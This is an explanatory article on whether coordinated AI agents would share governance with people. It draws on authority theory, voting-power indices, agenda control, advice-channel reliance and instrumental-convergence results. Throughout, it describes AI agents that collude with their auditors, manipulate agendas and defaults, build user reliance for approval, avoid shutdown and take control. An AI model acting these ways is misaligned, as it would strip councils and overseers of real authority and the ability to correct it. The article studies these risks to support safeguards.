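# Power-sharing between humans and coordinated AI agents: would machines give people a real role in governance?

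## What it would mean for AI agents to share power with people

Power-sharing between people and AI agents is an arrangement in which each side holds authority over common decisions that the other cannot override alone. AI agents are, roughly, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Large numbers of them acting together might share authority with people, only make use of them, or do without them. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study which of these to expect, drawing heavily on political philosophy and the economics of organisations. The question covers both AI systems that have acquired power of their own and those to which governments and firms have handed decisions.

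### A city budget under three arrangements

Suppose a city hands its yearly budget to several hundred AI agents. Some forecast tax revenue. Others draft a request for each department and bargain with one another until the requests fit the revenue. Once the year begins, another group orders asphalt and pays contractors. Some of this already happens. ABC News reports in *ChatGPT helps write this mayor's speeches* that ChatGPT helped draft a $5.6 billion budget for San Jose, California. Boston's chief information officer uses an agent from the AI company Anthropic to analyse city data and inform policy, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*. The bargaining among agents and the payments without a human signature are hypothetical.

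Under power-sharing, the city cannot spend money until the elected council votes, and the council can rewrite the spending plan. The agents also hold some authority. For example, the city charter might let them decide the order of bridge repairs, which the council could not change on its own. If the agents had no such authority, the city would have ordinary human control, with the agents as staff. Most of the worry is about the humans' share of power, so the main test is whether people keep their authority even when the agents' calculations favour something else.

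Agents could also keep the final decision and still employ people. They might hire engineers to inspect bridges, pay an accountant to sign the books because the law requires a human signature, and survey residents about parks. This is instrumental use, which means using people's labour, advice or legal standing without giving them authority over decisions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers a useful comparison, though it is discussing AI systems that work for other AI systems. A company's founders will happily hire stock clerks who do not share their goals, because the clerks have too little authority to redirect the company.

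Consultation can be sincere and still fall short of sharing power. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) describes how Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI to help gather the views of 8,000 residents for a 25-year growth plan. Residents informed the decisions, but civic leaders made them. If AI agents replaced those leaders, residents would have the same role as before, but no human would be deciding anything.

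In the remaining arrangement, the agents leave people out. Cameras and drones inspect the bridges, other agents keep the accounts, and the parks may be excellent even though nobody asks the residents about them.

Power-sharing and instrumental use can look alike to an observer, since people work and give opinions under both. They differ in what happens when people refuse. In FlaglerLive's *Why I Reject Mayor Norris's Flawed, AI-Generated Austerity Budget Proposal*, Theresa Pontieri, a council member in Palm Coast, Florida, objected that the mayor's resolution would merge the finance and procurement departments, which the city had already merged. The mayor replied that he had meant the text only as a shell for staff to adapt. Pontieri sits on the council that would have to pass such a resolution, so her refusal could help block it. A resident whom the agents only survey could raise the same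 objection, but it would not stop the budget.

### Agents, coordination and two kinds of authority

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* follows computer scientists in defining an agent as an entity that pursues a goal in an environment it perceives and gets feedback from. In most recent designs, a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, directs the other components and chooses the next step. Here, "AI agent" means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. A system that moves money in a budget is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only suggests a budget line is not. The boundary between the two is vague, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

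A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that interact and adapt to one another. Agents coordinate only when they choose their actions jointly, whether because they communicate, have an agreement or run on the same model. The last of these has no close human counterpart. A developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, which may act alike without exchanging a message that an auditor could find. Shared aims are not enough for coordination. Hammond and colleagues tuned one copy of an older language model to American driving rules and another to Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle in simulation. The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. The trial was small and its models are long out of date, so the rates mean little now, but it shows how much coordination can depend on common training.

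Authority can be formal or real. Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, with or without that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduces this distinction and uses a model to explain how different people can hold the two kinds of authority even when everyone follows the rules.

A superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none. The superior studies the options and learns their value with probability *E*; the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Study costs effort. A superior who has learned the options picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her. She accepts, because some of the unexamined alternatives are very bad and his proposal is better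 than a guess. Her expected gain, before the cost of study, is therefore

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council understands one budget item in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the agents understand nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The agents then decide 81% of items through their proposals, and the council, which holds every formal right, decides 10%. On the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

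The same formula also implies, less comfortably, that good agents give a council less reason to keep reading their proposals. With *e* held fixed, an increase in the council's chance of being informed is worth *B*(1 − *e·α*) per unit, and this shrinks as the agents become better informed and closer to the council's wishes. If *e* is 0.9, the figure is 0.82*B* for agents whose proposals serve the council badly (*α* = 0.2) and only 0.28*B* for agents whose proposals serve it well (*α* = 0.8). Reading less may be sensible while the agents stay good. Aghion and Tirole treat some loss of control as necessary to get initiative from a subordinate, and they list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards. A council facing several hundred fast-working agents would be both overloaded and pressed for time.

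All of this can happen without AI. In San Antonio, Texas, unelected staff write the budget that the council votes on. Texas Public Radio's *A divided council unites to claim more power over a budget process* (2026) quotes a councilman as saying that the staff's draft "usually ends up mostly untouched, because there is not enough time". All eleven members voted to hold monthly budget meetings, and they added a requirement that staff explain which of the council's ideas they had left out. The members already had the formal right to change the budget but lacked time and information, so they voted to give themselves both.

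Machines can widen the gap further. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that having a human in the loop does not guarantee control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes that people make the final decision wherever the stakes are high, provided that their choices truly shape the outcome. The missile crew's experience suggests that ensuring this influence is harder than giving people the final decision.

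*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even though the machine does not hold authority as an official does. This distinction matters little for the budget, because if the rules allocate money according to the agents' final figures, the people outside those rules have no say either way.

### How people could come to have no say

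A city council could lose its role in government in different ways. The agents might control the payment system and keep spending after the council has voted to stop them. The council might give up its review of individual budget lines after five uneventful years, and its vote on the total some years later. Or a mayor who alone controls the agents' instructions might use them to govern without the council. The first case is a seizure of power by AI systems, the second is delegation by an institution, and the third is command by a few people. Bales draws similar distinctions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, but in place of deliberate delegation describes AI spreading into so many settings that people can no longer understand or steer events.

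Each route calls for a different defence. To prevent seizure, the council needs agents that are either unwilling or unable to defy it. Delegation involves no defiance and every step is lawful, so somebody has to notice the steps' combined effect. This is the difficulty with what researchers call gradual disempowerment. When a few people command the agents, the problem may be that the agents obey them perfectly.

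When people delegate to AI agents, they can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a city has lost control if its agents work at cross purposes and no one can carry out a plan, even though nobody has gained control. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so the mayor who commands the agents may be firmly in control of the city while its residents are not.

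### Why power gained need not be power lost

Bales shows that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it, though much writing on AI takeover goes directly from one claim to the other. The inference fails as it stands because "power" changes meaning between the two claims. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. This argument concerns power-to, and one party's power-to can grow without anyone else's shrinking. If a researcher becomes rich by curing cancer, for example, the patients can also do more than before. Only illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, has a loser by definition.

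The conclusion may still be true, but it needs further premises. AI systems might take power over people to direct their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this requires systems strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. The systems must also gain more from force than from trade, which they might not, since people would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. AI systems might instead take the resources that people live on, whether or not people were useful or dangerous to them. That becomes likely if some systems have goals with no natural limit in scale or time, and much less likely if their goals are modest.

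Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if all the strong premises hold, but finds the existing arguments for those premises speculative. This seems right, but the analysis mostly leaves out groups of systems. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together do what one system with a boundless goal would do, and that a coalition might agree to seize control for the benefit of all its members, but leaves the interactions between systems for a separate paper. Those interactions are the central issue for coordinated agents, and modest goals are less reassuring in such agents than in a single system.

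### Living well without deciding

The distinction between kinds of power also separates welfare from authority. Bales uses *incapacitation* for the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, and *disenfranchisement* for the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it. On a smaller scale, agents with full control of a budget could provide good schools and clean water to residents who have no vote on either.

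Bales leaves open whether the galactic case even counts as disempowerment. One reason to think it matters comes from Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, who says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people depend on their agency to choose, and then to pursue, everything else they value. A more practical reason is that people who decide nothing have good schools only as long as whoever does decide keeps providing them. Bales similarly observes that many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity survives, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard against extinction.

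Having authority does not guarantee people's welfare either. San Antonio's council passed a 3.9% property tax increase that many of its members thought avoidable. Agents may well budget better than councils, but that would not settle who should have authority.

### From cooperative AI to working agents

The question comes partly from cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems could help people and machines solve cooperation problems. Earlier AI safety research had mostly considered one AI system and, often, one human. Its main concern was alignment, which means getting the system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond and colleagues argue that such alignment is not enough when there are many agents, because agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still cause a disaster together.

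They sort the failures by what the agents aim at and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together, as in the driving trial. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, for instance between sellers in a market, or between an agent and the second agent that is supposed to check it. Seven conditions make such failures more likely:

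- private information
- the structure of the network that connects the agents
- selection pressures in training and use
- unstable feedback
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that emerge only in the group
- weak security

Collusion may be the most important of these failures for power-sharing. A council that cannot read everything will rely on some agents to audit others, and if the auditors cooperate with the agents they audit, the council loses whatever real authority it had. There is less evidence on emergent goals. Hammond and colleagues called that part of their work speculative and knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk.

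PYMNTS reports that more than half of American federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a written procedure for shutting the agents off. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* warned that current rules do not prepare anyone for interactions between agents from different developers. It called for agent identification, tests of agents in groups, and automatic containment. These measures would help people see what agents do and stop them, but they do not settle who makes the decisions.

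Judging whether coordinated agents would give people a real part in government first requires a way to recognise one, since a council that signs everything is still formally sovereign. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, suggest tracking how many humans belong to decisive coalitions, the sets of decision-makers who settle an outcome whenever they agree. People's role also depends on the agents' own inclinations and, if those are unfriendly, on what the agents could still need from people. If they stopped needing people, people's position would depend on how the agents dealt with one another, and it is disputed whether laws and property rights that agents keep among themselves would go on protecting people. It would also depend on whether a party that has become much stronger would keep an earlier promise to share power. Experiments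 in which groups of agents govern, alone or with people, bear on several of these questions. Two further problems are the danger that a few people use coordinated agents to rule everyone else, and how to design institutions in which a human refusal is binding.

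## How to tell a real role in decisions from a nominal one

### Who can settle a decision

A council's formal powers are easier to look up than its actual influence. One way to start assessing that influence is to ask which groups could settle an outcome if their members agreed. Moon and Boudreaux build their model on these groups, which are called decisive coalitions in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

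In a council of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the city eliminates two of the seats through automation, three people remain and any two of them suffice. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. If the city instead gives two of the five seats to AI agents, which is AI enfranchisement, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three. Each includes a person, but only one consists entirely of people. With a third seat, the agents can decide alone and the people no longer can. Yet the average human share of a minimal coalition falls only from 60% to 40%, which looks like a modest change. An auditor should therefore also record whether any decisive coalition contains no people, and whether any contains only people.

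The remaining route in the model is AI agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but shapes which alternatives reach the people who do. Boudreaux told RAND that this would be "practically invisible", because people would not know about the options left out. Counting voting coalitions would not reveal it either, because the five-person council would still have its ten coalitions of three people. An auditor would have to count whoever prepares the options as part of the deciding group, and would then find that no coalition can pass anything new without the AI system.

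In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The same structure appears in work that followed Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow showed that if a group ranks three or more options consistently, respects unanimity, and compares any two options without regard to the others, one member must be a dictator. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) recounts that some weaker versions of the consistency requirement lead to oligarchy instead. The oligarchs decide whenever they all agree, and each can block a change.

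Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to test how AI systems affect who makes decisions. Current evaluations of capability and safety don't measure this. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures of political institutions from faults in a model's reliability, so an agent could pass every reliability test and still leave a council with nothing to decide. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high, and long-term monitoring, since no single step towards the end state has to look alarming.

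### Votes and voting power

When votes carry different weights, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, made this point in 1965 about the county board of Nassau County, New York. As he described the rules, six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, so the other three could never change the result, although they represented about 16% of the population. Banzhaf had misread some details of the county's rules, but his arithmetic is right for the rules he described.

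A member is critical to a coalition if it has enough votes to win with them but not without them. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions to which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose three AI agents hold 26 votes each and people hold 22, which they cast together. If a measure needs 51 votes, any two agents can pass it with 52, but one agent and the people have only 48. The people's votes never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so their 22% share gives them no voting power.

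If the quota rises to 67, two agents fall short, but any three of the four members have enough votes. The winning coalitions are the four groups of three, in which everyone is critical, and the group of all four, in which nobody is. Each member is therefore critical three times out of a total of twelve, which gives the people a quarter of the power. This result depends on the agents voting independently. If they vote as a bloc of 78, they can pass anything without the people, who again have no power.

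At a quota of 80, even 78 votes are too few, so the people have a veto.

| Quota | People's share of power, agents independent | People's share of power, agents as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 80 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With independent agents, the people's index is the same at quotas of 67 and 80, but a related measure differs. If every other member votes by coin toss, the people's vote changes the result 37.5% of the time at 67 and 12.5% of the time at 80. The higher quota protects the people from being outvoted, since they can block any proposal, but it also makes it harder for them to get anything done, since they can pass a proposal only if all three agents agree.

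The index treats votes as independent coin tosses. This is a serious problem for AI agents, since copies of one model may vote alike without agreeing to. If, at a quota of 67, the three agents vote identically 90% of the time and independently otherwise, the people's chance of changing the result drops from 37.5% to under 4%. An auditor therefore needs the agents' voting records as well as the charter, and should focus on votes where agents and people wanted different outcomes.

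The human veto also depends on people voting together. If 22 people cast one vote each and the AI agents vote as a bloc of 78, the bloc needs only two of those people to reach the quota of 80, so the veto works only if at least 21 refuse. For a bare majority of twelve people to block a decision, the quota would have to be 89.

The quota of 80 also complicates the end state in the RAND model. With independent agents, the only winning coalition contains all four members, so a single minimal coalition is decisive for everything, but the people have a veto in it. Any unanimity rule has the same structure. Such a rule may well be hard to reverse, because every member can block a change to it, but whether humans lose agency depends on who belongs to the coalition.

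### What a veto is worth when agents set the agenda

The benefit of a veto depends on what happens after people reject a proposal and on who decides what they can choose between. Suppose people have the secure veto at a quota of 80, but only the agents can make proposals, one a year. People want to spend $50 million on parks and like a budget less the further it is from that figure. The agents want $100 million. If rejection leaves last year's $50 million in place, people can get exactly what they want by rejecting any other amount. If rejection leaves the parks with nothing, people with the same voting power would accept even $99 million, because it is closer to $50 million than zero is.

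Agents who control what happens if a proposal is rejected therefore don't need to overrule anyone. They could let the old maintenance contracts lapse before the vote and not offer a $50 million plan that people would have preferred. People would then approve the larger budget, believing it was the only way to keep the parks open.

People who disagree among themselves are in an even weaker position. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) consider an agenda setter who has no vote and an odd number of voters who decide by majority. The setter makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the policy that has survived so far, and the last survivor takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and nobody can commit in advance to how they will act in later rounds. Ali and colleagues call the situation manipulable if, for every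 policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. They find that the setter has "dictatorial power" in manipulable situations.

A division of money shows how this can happen. Three districts share $90 million equally, and an agent wants the money for its own project. It first offers $31 million each to the first two districts and nothing to the third, which leaves $28 million for the project. The first two districts gain, so they vote yes. It then offers $32 million to the first district, nothing to the second and $1 million to the third. The first and third approve, and the project now has $57 million. Finally, it offers nothing to the first, $1 million to the second and $2 million to the third. The second and third approve, and the project has $87 million. Each offer passes because it gives two of the three districts more than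 they had in the previous round.

These districts are short-sighted, but the setter still wins in Ali and colleagues' model, where voters foresee the later rounds. To resist, a majority would have to promise to turn down a tempting offer, and its members have no way to enforce that promise.

The situation is not manipulable if people agree on one ranking of the options and must consent to any change, because they prefer nothing to their shared favourite. The result also requires the setter to have sole control of what comes to a vote. If a district could propose restoring the equal split after the last round, the sequence would not be safe for the agent. Voting power calculations do not measure this control, since an agent with no vote has a Banzhaf index of zero even when it gets everything it wants.

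### How information moves authority

People with a secure veto and the right to propose still have to know enough to use them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior leaves real authority to her subordinate. Each side chooses how much effort to put into becoming informed, and each side's choice affects the other's.

*E* and *e* are again the chances that the superior and the subordinate learn the options. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his is worth *α·B* to her on average and *b* to him. Each side studies until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

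(1 − *α·e*)*B* = the superior's marginal cost of study

(1 − *E*)*b* = the subordinate's marginal cost of study

The first equation implies that a superior has less reason to study when the agents are good. The second implies that a subordinate studies less when his superior is likely to overrule him. A city that checks everything may therefore get less initiative from its agents if they have a stake of their own in the result.

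Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of better information. Let *B* and *b* both be 1, let *α* be 0.8, and let study reduce the council's payoff by *E*² and the agents' by *e*². In equilibrium, the council settles 37.5% of items on its own knowledge, the agents settle about 20% through their proposals, and nobody knows enough to act on the rest. If better AI halves the reduction for the agents, the council's share falls to about 17% and the agents' share rises to about 69%. The council's expected gain, after subtracting *E*², rises from 0.39 to 0.69. Without any rule change or deception, the council is better off by its own standards but settles less than half as many items on its own knowledge.

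This may be how most people would lose real authority to competent agents, and each step is hard to object to. But the gain depends on *α* staying high, and a council that has stopped studying the options is badly placed to notice if the agents' aims drift from its own.

The agents may also choose what to tell the council. Suppose the superior's favourite project gives the subordinate a fraction *β* of what his own favourite would. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from making the superior better informed only if *β* is greater than *e*, the probability that he understands the options himself. If the agents understand nine items in ten, they gain from helping the council understand the options only if the council's favourites would give them more than 90% of what their own would. A subordinate who holds the formal right to decide has no such reason to withhold information, because the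 superior cannot use it to overrule him. People who keep the right to decide may therefore hear less from their agents. AI agents that don't care which project wins would not have this incentive, but how many agents are like that is an open question.

Aghion and Tirole describe a way for an uninformed superior to still use her veto. If she can verify what the subordinate shows her, she can refuse to approve any project until he proves that it would not harm her. A council could demand the same proof from its agents. If someone on its side could check the evidence, the council could rule out the worst budgets, though it would not learn which one was best.

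Dividing formal authority among many people weakens it further, because they share the benefit of intervening, so each has less reason to study the issue. In a city of half a million residents, hardly anyone gains enough from reading the budget to justify spending an evening on it.

### When the agents only advise

An arrangement in which the agents can only advise, with no vote and no control over the agenda, looks like the safest one because people may ignore them at any time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines whether it stays safe as people come to rely on the advice.

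The model has one person and one advisor. In each round the person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades without use, and *η* is how strongly the advisor's latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and after a year can no longer find the way alone.

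Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the advisor says. This equals what their best plan achieves if the advice is as harmful as possible. The main assumption, called Echo, is that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done unaided. This is realistic for a language model, which can produce almost any text. Under Echo, relying more on the advisor never raises what the person can guarantee, and typically lowers it, whatever their goals.

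If each round counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and a round is worth at most 1, a person at reliance *ε* loses at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*)². That can still be a lot. With *γ* at 0.9, the most anyone could get over time is 10, and a person at a reliance of only 5% could lose as much as 5, because one bad turn early on can spoil many later rounds.

An advisor that is rewarded for approval can have a reason to build up reliance, even if it has no wish for power. In the model, each unit of reliance raises people's approval of the same answer by *α* (a different *α* from the one in Aghion and Tirole's model). In each round the advisor can give the most helpful answer, or give up a little approval, *c*, to send a message that builds reliance. Sending that message is worthwhile for the advisor only if the relationship lasts long enough.

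In Oberman's numerical example, *α* is 1, *c* is 0.1, *η* is 0.01, *γ* is 0.95, and reliance does not fade. One reliance-building message at the start of a session subtracts 0.1 from the advisor's reward and raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. Over 15 rounds, the discounted gains total about 0.097, so the message is a net loss. Over 16 rounds, they total about 0.102, so it is a net gain. If the session never ends, the advisor's best policy is to keep building reliance for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows the advice 47% of the time. The reward function is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the length of the session.

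Oberman then considers several safeguards. One is to check before release that no single message can move a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance. Every message passes, since people who follow advice 10% of the time cannot be moved by it more than 10% of the time, so the check does not show how high reliance will climb. An outside limit on reliance works better because it also limits how much of their guarantee a person can lose at any moment, but it does not undo what has already happened. For example, if selling the city's reservoir is a bad and permanent decision, and the advisor recommends it in every round, a 5% limit on reliance leaves only about an 8% chance that the city still owns the reservoir after 50 rounds.

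Wiping the advisor's memory and resetting the person's reliance often enough would remove the advisor's incentive to build that reliance. But a trusting user may start each session already relying heavily on the advisor, and resets cannot restore a lost reservoir either. Both limits and resets also restrict good advice along with bad.

Oberman also describes a benevolent advisor that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing in practice, but they can guarantee less as they rely on the advisor more, because they could not resist if the advice changed. The same is true of a council with good agents. Even if the budget matches the council's wishes every year, that is no evidence that the council could have had a different one.

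These are theorems about a simplified person, and Oberman tests none of them on real users. People in the model either obey the advice or ignore it. They never use it to form a better plan of their own, which is what good advice is usually for, and this omission makes advice look more dangerous than it is. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill through disuse, which probably makes advice look safer than it is.

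The model also concerns one person at a time, and a shared advisor can have more influence over a group than over any of its members. Suppose eleven council members each follow the same advice 30% of the time and otherwise vote by coin toss. The recommended side wins a majority about 85% of the time. Much of this effect would disappear if each member had a separate advisor and the advisors disagreed.

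### Signs of a real role

An auditor can read voting rules in a document but has to observe most other signs of a real role. Boudreaux told RAND that the trends to watch are how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Researchers can also measure these things in experiments on mixed groups of people and agents.

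The rate of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. A council that never overrides its agents may be satisfied, too busy to look, or convinced that refusal is pointless. It helps to count attempted overrides separately from successful ones, and to check a few months later whether the successful ones held. If the agents bring back a rejected item in every budget until it passes, the council has not really overruled them. The city could also plant a few errors that an informed council would want to reject. If the council finds them and its refusals hold, a low rate of overrides on ordinary items probably means the council is satisfied.

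The time people have to decide is easier to measure. A council that meets for ten hours a month and receives 600 items has one minute for each, the same time the missile crew in Iraq had to override their system. *AI as Strategist* (2026) warns that people may become "helpless observers" once machines make strategy at their own speed. The default for undecided items also matters. If items take effect unless the council objects, the agents gain authority by sending more of them. If items lapse without approval, the council keeps its veto, but some bridges may not get repaired.

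The origins of adopted measures show who has the power to propose. If every item in the final budget started as an agent's draft, the council may have little power beyond a veto. An auditor could check whether a member can get a cost estimate for a different plan and bring that plan to a vote without the agents' help. The auditor should also count how many human proposals pass, because at the quota of 80, people could always put their plan to a vote but any one agent could stop it.

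People may also be able to reverse a decision, but the cost of reversing it matters as much as the right to do so. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later at a cost, which she does only when the harm is greater than that cost. If cancelling the agents' contracts costs $5 million, a rational council will tolerate any mistake that does less harm than that, so the agents have real authority over decisions with smaller stakes.

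When people have delegated decisions to whole systems of agents, taking them back may become harder over time. Boudreaux notes that AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, that people may by then lack the skills to use it, and that removing systems from many institutions at once would be complex and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutions they would need to do so. For example, a city could have its staff prepare one department's budget without the agents every year and record how long it takes. If the work takes three weeks one year and three months a few years later, the council's right to dismiss the agents has become much harder to use, even if it is still in the charter.

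## Whether AI agents are inclined to share power

How much a city needs its own budget expertise depends partly on whether its AI agents would try to keep or extend their authority. Much of the argument that they would comes from mathematical work on agents whose goals are unknown. The opposing argument is that trained systems may not resemble those agents and might care about people.

### Why most goals might favour power

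Bales examines the argument, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would all seek money, technology and other sources of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. As in Oberman's model, each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and the agent always follows the best possible plan. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do on average, across a range of possible rewards:

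POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the best total reward available from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front turns the total into a weighted average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, it averages 9/10.

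A similar calculation shows why such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about its final state, and can either accept shutdown or carry on and settle in one of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so carrying on is best in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if one choice leads to a copy of all the options that another offers, and perhaps to more, the first choice is better under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

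The theorem concerns optimal plans, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to any decision-making method that depends on expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says the prediction holds to the extent that a system has learned to optimise the reward used in its training. It is an open question how far current AI agents do this.

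The mathematics also shows little about how agents would treat other people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who plan far ahead would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how well we could predict an agent's choices while knowing almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney models the agent as moving through a decision tree and always taking the branch with the highest expected utility. Its goals are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes.

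Suppose a city's agents can remove the council's veto without losing anything. They could still do everything they could do with the veto in place, such as passing a budget the council would have approved, and they would gain some new possibilities. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that adds to its possibilities in this way. If the new possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that option, and would even take a small risk to get it.

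In most real choices, each position offers something the other lacks. For example, removing a council's veto may cost money or lose the council's cooperation. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict which of them an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

An example with four possible budgets illustrates his proof. In one position, an agent can rule out any one budget, and chance then picks one of the other three with equal probability. In the other, the agent can raise one budget's probability to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An agent that finds three of the budgets fine and the fourth terrible prefers to rule one out, because this raises its chance of an acceptable budget from 5/6 to certainty. An agent that wants only one of the budgets prefers to raise its probability, because the chance of getting that budget is then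 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please from agents that are hard to please. An easily pleased agent is a much better partner in government. It could let people choose the budget as long as it could veto the worst one.

The same difference affects how tempting it would be to take full control. Suppose shared power gives an agent a fraction *s* of what full control would give it, and a failed attempt at control gives it nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than *s*. An agent with *s* = 0.9 would need better than a 90% chance, while one with *s* = 0.1 would need only better than 10%. Tarsney similarly concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents of this kind unless they already had very good prospects without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. The theory is much less useful for predicting what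 agents will do in a world where many powers compete and none can hope to come close to absolute power.

Tarsney does not model coalitions, but coordination could move agents from the second situation to the first. Suppose *s* is 0.5, and an agent has a 5% chance of taking control alone but a 60% chance as part of a large group. If the group consists of copies with the same goal, success gives each copy everything it wants, so the attempt is worth 0.6, which is better than sharing. If the members want different things and each expects only 70% of what it could get by ruling alone, the attempt is worth 0.42, which is worse than sharing. Disagreement among agents may therefore protect people even when every agent would like more power.

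Power in Tarsney's sense is close to what Bales calls "power-to", so one side can gain it without the other losing any. Agents and people would compete for power to the extent that they wanted different things and neither would defer to the other.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) does not dispute that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this does not mean agents would pursue it whatever they had to sacrifice. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

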